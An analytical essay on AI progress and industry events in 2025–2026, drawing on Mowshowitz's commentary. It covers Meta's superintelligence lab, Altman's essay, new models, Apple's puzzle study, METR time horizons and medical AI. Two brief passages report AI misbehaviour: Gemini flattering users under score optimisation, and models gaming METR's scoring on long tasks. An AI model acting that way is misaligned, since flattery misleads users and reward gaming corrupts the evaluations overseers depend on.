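Mowshowitz thought the hiring campaign showed that Washington was confused. Meta had named its lab after superintelligence, and OpenAI said openly that it was trying to build it. At the White House, David Sacks spoke of winning a race against China. By Mowshowitz's account, he meant winning the largest share of the markets for chips and models. Mowshowitz quoted Dave Kasten, who found it odd that Congress did not believe the companies' public statements about their plans.

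The argument for market share, as Mowshowitz reported it, is that countries unable to buy American chips will buy Chinese ones and then adopt Chinese models and software. Sales also pay for research, and a government may have some influence over countries that depend on its suppliers. Mowshowitz replied that China had few advanced chips to sell and that Huawei could not even meet demand at home. He also thought that buying a chip does not commit the buyer to a particular model. In AI #122 he was more respectful of the analyst Samuel Hammond, who expected dominance to depend on having enough computing power to run billions of AI agents. Mowshowitz doubted this forecast but considered it possible, and he called the focus on sales absurd.

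Altman (2025) gave the clearest statement of OpenAI's aims that month in "The Gentle Singularity", published on 10 June, which described OpenAI as above all "a superintelligence research company". He wrote that the takeoff had started, and that AI tools which speed up AI research were already an early form of self-improvement. He expected systems that could produce novel insights in 2026, and perhaps robots doing real-world tasks in 2027. He wrote that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. He predicted that whole classes of jobs would disappear, but that society would grow rich enough to consider new policies, and that people would find new things to do because they care about one another far more than about machines.

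Altman proposed solving the alignment problem first, so that AI systems reliably pursue what people collectively want over the long term. Under his proposal, developers would then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without letting any person, company or country control too much of it.

Mowshowitz thanked Altman for publishing the essay, then criticized it in detail in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He noted that people in 1000 BC also loved their families and swam in lakes, so Altman was promising little more than that humans would be alive. He rejected the comparison with earlier changes in work because a superintelligence would do the new jobs better too. For a time, a human working with a computer could beat a computer alone at chess, but eventually the human added nothing. He made an exception for activities that count only if a person does them. This could cover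 a good deal of the work Altman had in mind, but it would not give people much control over anything else.

Mowshowitz also found Altman's plan contradictory, because individual users cannot be free to direct AI systems as they like if those systems follow what humanity collectively wants. Altman had partly anticipated this by proposing that users have freedom within "broad bounds" set by society, so the two goals can coexist in principle. But he did not say who would set the bounds or how anyone would solve alignment. Mowshowitz understood why a chief executive would avoid naming painful trade-offs early, but objected that Altman had called for a conversation about these questions while avoiding it himself.

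Meta's use of "superintelligence" is a weaker example for Mowshowitz's argument. In later announcements, Meta uses the phrase "personal superintelligence" and describes assistants that remember what matters to a user and carry out tasks. A company selling such assistants could plausibly be competing for market share, as Sacks supposed, even if its researchers hope for much more.

### What the new lab produced

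The lab had a troubled start. In August 2025 Meta divided its AI organisation into four groups, its fourth reorganisation in about six months, and paused hiring. At least two recruits returned to OpenAI within weeks. In October Meta cut about 600 AI jobs but spared the small group with the most expensive hires, and in November its longtime chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, announced he was leaving.

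The quick returns are the best evidence for Mowshowitz's view, because high pay did not make those people stay. The pause is weaker evidence, since Meta described it as ordinary planning and a company that has just hired dozens of people has reason to stop and organise them. The reorganisations had also begun before most of the recruits arrived, so the new pay cannot have caused the earlier ones. WIRED has described a different morale problem among engineers whom Meta reassigned, without giving them a choice, to help an AI with tasks it could not do. They complained that the work was easy and left them without a purpose. This supports the complaint that Meta is an unpleasant place to work, but it is little evidence about researchers who came for the money.

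Andrew Tulloch co-founded Thinking Machines, Murati's start-up, where Axios reported in August 2025 that nobody had accepted Meta's offers. He joined Meta that October, which shows that an early refusal was not always final. According to Albergotti's *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (2026), he left in September 2026, after delaying his departure until the company had launched its new models and assistant. The delay may suggest that he cared about more than money, although the timing of his stock payments could also explain it. His reason for leaving remained unclear, according to Free Press Journal's *Top-Paid Meta AI Researcher Andrew Tulloch Exits Company* (2026).

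Meta could still attract well-known people a year after its first offers. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reported in August that Metz had joined the lab. He had left OpenAI for Thinking Machines and returned to OpenAI earlier that year. Because researchers move between companies this often, a few departures from Meta do not show that its recruits were unusually disloyal.

The lab's models are a more direct test of whether it could do good work. It released the first, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, a little over nine months after Meta announced the lab. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* described a reasoning model that could work with images, use tools and coordinate several agents. An improved version followed in July, with large gains in coding and computer use, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*. In October the company released its most capable models so far.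 Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) reported state-of-the-art performance on personal and professional tasks for AI agents. The strongest models overall still come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but Meta now leads on these agent tasks, which matter commercially.

This counts against the stronger form of the adverse-selection argument, that people hired for money would not care enough to do excellent work. It does not prove that the offers were worth the money, because Meta also had enormous computing resources and nobody knows how a cheaper team would have done with them. MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) mentions a three-year plan to spend more than $600 billion in the United States.

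In AI #122, Mowshowitz also saw one reason for hope in the expensive hires. He agreed with Tyler John, who expected Wang, Gross and Friedman to be much less dismissive of safety than LeCun. Mowshowitz reasoned that talented people would realise that what they were building might be dangerous. In late June 2026 Meta hired a group of safety specialists from the start-up Virtue AI, including the Berkeley professor Dawn Song. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* that the company parted with them about three months later. Stone cited clashing work styles and said the lab was still focused on safety and alignment, according to Jeon (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24. That explanation may be true, and one failed hire is little evidence about the lab's other safety work, but Meta lost the specialists less than two weeks before it released its most capable models.

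## The models of mid-2025 and what they showed about progress

Three developers that were ahead of Meta released new models within two weeks of each other. DeepSeek's R1-0528 came out on 28 May 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 0605 on 5 June and OpenAI's o3-pro on 10 June. All three are reasoning models, trained to work through intermediate steps before answering. People who thought AI progress was about to slow had some evidence for their view. Mowshowitz thought each new model was better in some respects but none was a large advance. In June, researchers at Apple argued that reasoning models might be running into a fundamental limit, and by early July new measurements of Anthropic's models were lower than some forecasters had expected.

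### Three updates

When o3-pro came out, Mowshowitz put off his review to gather more information, as he usually does with a new model. He thinks early impressions of DeepSeek's original R1 were badly wrong. R1 set off a panic in January 2025 in which stocks lost about a trillion dollars in value. In *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment* (2025), he argued that it takes a while to learn how good a model is, and that R1's unfamiliar style and the general excitement made it seem better than it was.

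He gave several other reasons for the panic. People compared the computing cost of one DeepSeek training run, about $6 million, with the entire budgets of American companies. DeepSeek also offered a free, well-designed app that showed users the model's reasoning, which was new at the time. And R1 appeared just before a series of American releases, so DeepSeek looked closer to the lead than it would two weeks later.

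The May update had none of these advantages. DeepSeek said its performance was approaching that of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a statement quoted in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1-0528* by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). Few people checked, and shares in the chip maker Nvidia, which had fallen in January, rose 4%. Mowshowitz took the silence as evidence that the model was not at the frontier, because people would have been "screaming" about a cheap, freely downloadable model that good. This argument is weak, since he had just explained that R1's fame owed much to things other than its quality.

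The test scores he quoted from the research group Epoch AI are better evidence. On a set of very hard science questions, R1-0528 scored 76% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84%. On competition mathematics, R1-0528 scored 66% and o3 scored 84%. The forecaster Peter Wildeford put DeepSeek between 4 and 11 months behind the best American models, depending on the test. Mowshowitz suspected that the real gap was larger. Users had noticed that R1-0528's style now resembled Gemini's, which suggested that DeepSeek had trained it on Gemini's outputs, a method that lets a company follow the leaders quickly but not overtake them.

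Google replaced version 0506 of Gemini 2.5 Pro with version 0605. It reported gains in coding, science and mathematics, and a 24-point rise on LMArena, a site that ranks models by asking users to choose between two answers. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro from 0506 to 0605* (2025), Mowshowitz called the update mixed. The model slipped on another benchmark, LiveBench, and users complained that it flattered them constantly. He thought these problems came from optimising for scores like LMArena's, because the people who judge a model's personality tend to reward flattery.

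Google had also tested whether Gemini 2.5 could at least double the speed of AI development, and concluded "likely no". Mowshowitz was glad that Google admitted some doubt, though he would have been surprised if any model could do that yet.

OpenAI's o3-pro was o3 with much more computing power applied to each question. It came with the $200-a-month ChatGPT subscription. In *o3 turns pro* (2025), Mowshowitz found its answers better than o3's but often not worth a wait of fifteen minutes or more. Reviewers preferred o3-pro's answers to o3's about 64% of the time. Under Elo, the chess rating system that LMArena uses, that is a lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.64/0.36), or about 100 points, enough for first place on the site. Mowshowitz warned against reading the result that way because the two models give very similar answers, so a small but consistent improvement wins more votes than it would against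 an unrelated model.

Tyler Cowen reported that o3-pro invented facts far less often than o3, but a benchmark that measures this showed almost no change. Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI had released what was probably the most powerful model available without updating its system card, the document that describes a model's safety tests. He would have accepted a short statement that the old tests still applied.

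He thought OpenAI's other announcement, an 80% cut in the price of o3, mattered more for many purposes. The model now cost $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. (Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.) Ted Sanders, a manager at OpenAI, said in a comment that Willison reposted that the cheaper model had the same weights. The group behind the ARC reasoning test found the model's results on the test unchanged. Software that ran o3 many times on one task now cost a fifth as much to run. Mowshowitz thought the price of a given quality of answer would almost certainly fall at least tenfold again.

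### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used four puzzles instead of the usual mathematics tests, because models may have seen the answers to those tests in training. They could also make the puzzles harder one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A tower of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

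The Apple team compared versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning, and also tested o3-mini. On the easiest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better and wrote much less. Reasoning helped on puzzles of medium difficulty. On the hardest puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models also began to reason less, although they were well below their output limits. Even giving them the solution procedure did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current methods might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

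A Twitter post with 12 million views claimed that Apple had proved reasoning models don't reason. In his reply, *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)* (2025), Mowshowitz did not dispute Apple's experiments but blamed the paper's abstract for the headlines. Later that week he recommended a longer response by the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan and mentioned another by Alex Lawsen.

Their simplest point was that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, yet the Apple team had marked the models wrong for not finding one. Chan also pointed out that a ten-disk tower takes 1,023 moves, which he could hardly write out by hand without a mistake. He would write a short program instead. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, asked several models to write such a program for fifteen disks. They did very well, though he ran too few trials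 for a firm result.

The programs show only that the models knew the method, which is in many textbooks. Shojaee and colleagues were testing whether the models could carry it out.

Other critics said the models had run out of space. Lawsen calculated that a move takes about ten tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for a tower of 12 disks. He acknowledged that most of the models failed before nine disks and suggested that they chose to stop early, since one had written that it would stop to avoid making its answer too long.

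In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible crossings and all towers above 12 disks, and their main finding still held. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Eight disks take 255 moves, and the first wrong move typically came around move 40. An illegal move at that point is a mistake, even if the model also tends to avoid long answers. Most of the models also failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

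The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, wrote in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, that it was embarrassing that they could not reliably solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that a beginner's program can solve. Mowshowitz credited Colin Fraser with the cleanest version of the pessimistic case. Fraser argued that anything that can reliably carry out a sequence of logical steps can solve the puzzle, so the models, which can't solve it, can't reliably carry out the steps.

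Mowshowitz replied that failing one test, especially an awkward one, does not prove a general inability. He could solve a tower of more than three disks in his head, but he would refuse to. He is right that the paper does not establish a fundamental barrier. But part of Fraser's argument holds because he said "reliably", and the early mistakes do show that these models were unreliable at long procedures. Researchers can measure how unreliable they were and how fast they were improving.

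### Time horizons and the pace of progress

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures this with what it calls a time horizon. It first estimates how long each of a set of tasks takes a human expert. It then runs a model on the tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to task length, as described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of an hour means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take an expert an hour, though the model may work much faster.

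At the start of July 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 80 minutes for Claude Opus 4 and 65 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 90 minutes for the older o3. Wildeford concluded that o3 had been more of an outlier than he had thought and that progress was perhaps slightly slower. Eli Lifland agreed, although he had helped write AI 2027, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years.

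In AI #123, Mowshowitz said Opus 4's disappointing horizon had to lengthen people's forecasts somewhat, because a very long one would certainly have shortened them. He cited a rule called conservation of expected evidence, which says a forecast should already equal the average of the forecasts one would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. For example, if there was a one-in-four chance of a score high enough to bring someone's date forward by three months, the other possible scores must push it back by one month on average. The change was small because the measurements are noisy.

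He had less patience with forecasts that moved for other reasons. Dwarkesh Patel joked that after four weeks away from San Francisco he expected human-level AI in 2036. Another writer proposed that worried people should relax if life in 2028 still felt much as it did in 2025. Mowshowitz said 2028 was too early to relax just because human-level AI had not arrived. But if the best models after thirty months were not substantially stronger than o3 and Opus 4, he would take that as strong evidence of a slowdown.

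Forecasters with excellent records had also underestimated AI progress. In a study he discussed in the same issue, the typical "superforecaster" expected AI to match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems in 2034. The typical biology expert expected this in 2030, but a model had already done it by April 2025.

In June, Mowshowitz had quoted the writer Benjamin Todd's simple reason to expect fast growth. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of making a fatal mistake in every ten minutes of work. Its chance of getting through *n* such periods is 0.9ⁿ, which falls to one half after about 66 minutes, roughly the level of the best models at the time. If the error rate falls to 1%, the model's chance of completing a ten-hour task, which has 60 periods, is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. Todd said the error rate had been halving every four months. At that pace, a tenfold reduction takes a little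 over a year.

Todd added that people may also have a fixed but lower error rate. A LessWrong reader objected that mistakes are often more like bugs in a program. A child who confuses multiplication with addition gets a whole class of problems wrong until someone clears up the confusion, and then gets them all right. If AI mistakes are like this, a model's chance of success depends on what a task involves as well as how long it is, and progress can come in jumps.

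The Apple data support the reader. Claude made more than 100 correct moves on a ten-disk tower but went wrong before the fiftieth move on a twelve-disk one. A constant error rate would have given runs of similar length. In River Crossing, Claude went wrong after about four moves. METR had also found that models that could do an hour of programming could manage only about a minute of operating a computer through its screen. Todd's formula is still a fair guide to the average over many different tasks, which is what a time horizon describes.

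Horizons then grew much faster than the July scores suggested. By March 2026, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. That is eight times o3's 90 minutes, so the horizon had doubled three times in under eleven months. At METR's older estimate of one doubling every seven months, three doublings would have taken 21 months. METR had changed its set of tasks in between, but its new estimates for older models mostly fell within the old margins of error, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR now puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days, close to Todd's four months.

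The longest horizons are the least certain. METR reviewed runs on tasks of more than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate because the model had gamed the scoring. Its current tasks are also too easy to show how far the best models have come. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, and it has published no horizon for several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

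An analysis from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of the computing budget. But in "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026", METR (November 2026) used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up likely came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

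### Microsoft's diagnostic system

Medicine provides a second test of the claims of mid-2025. In AI #123, Mowshowitz covered a Microsoft system that diagnosed patients far more accurately than doctors. Both started with basic information about a case, then asked questions and ordered tests. He found the headline results very impressive but passed on several criticisms from Dominic Ng. Microsoft had included no healthy patients or unsolved cases. It had also barred the doctors from searching the web, consulting colleagues or using UpToDate, a reference many doctors rely on. Mowshowitz suspected that the loss of UpToDate mattered most, and called the comparison unfair.

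In a later study, published in *Science*, Microsoft let generalist physicians use reference materials. "Building Medical Superintelligence" (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports that the AI was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the physicians on 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The comparison still favours the AI on the hardest cases, since a generalist would probably call a specialist in practice. This objection is weaker for the emergency cases.
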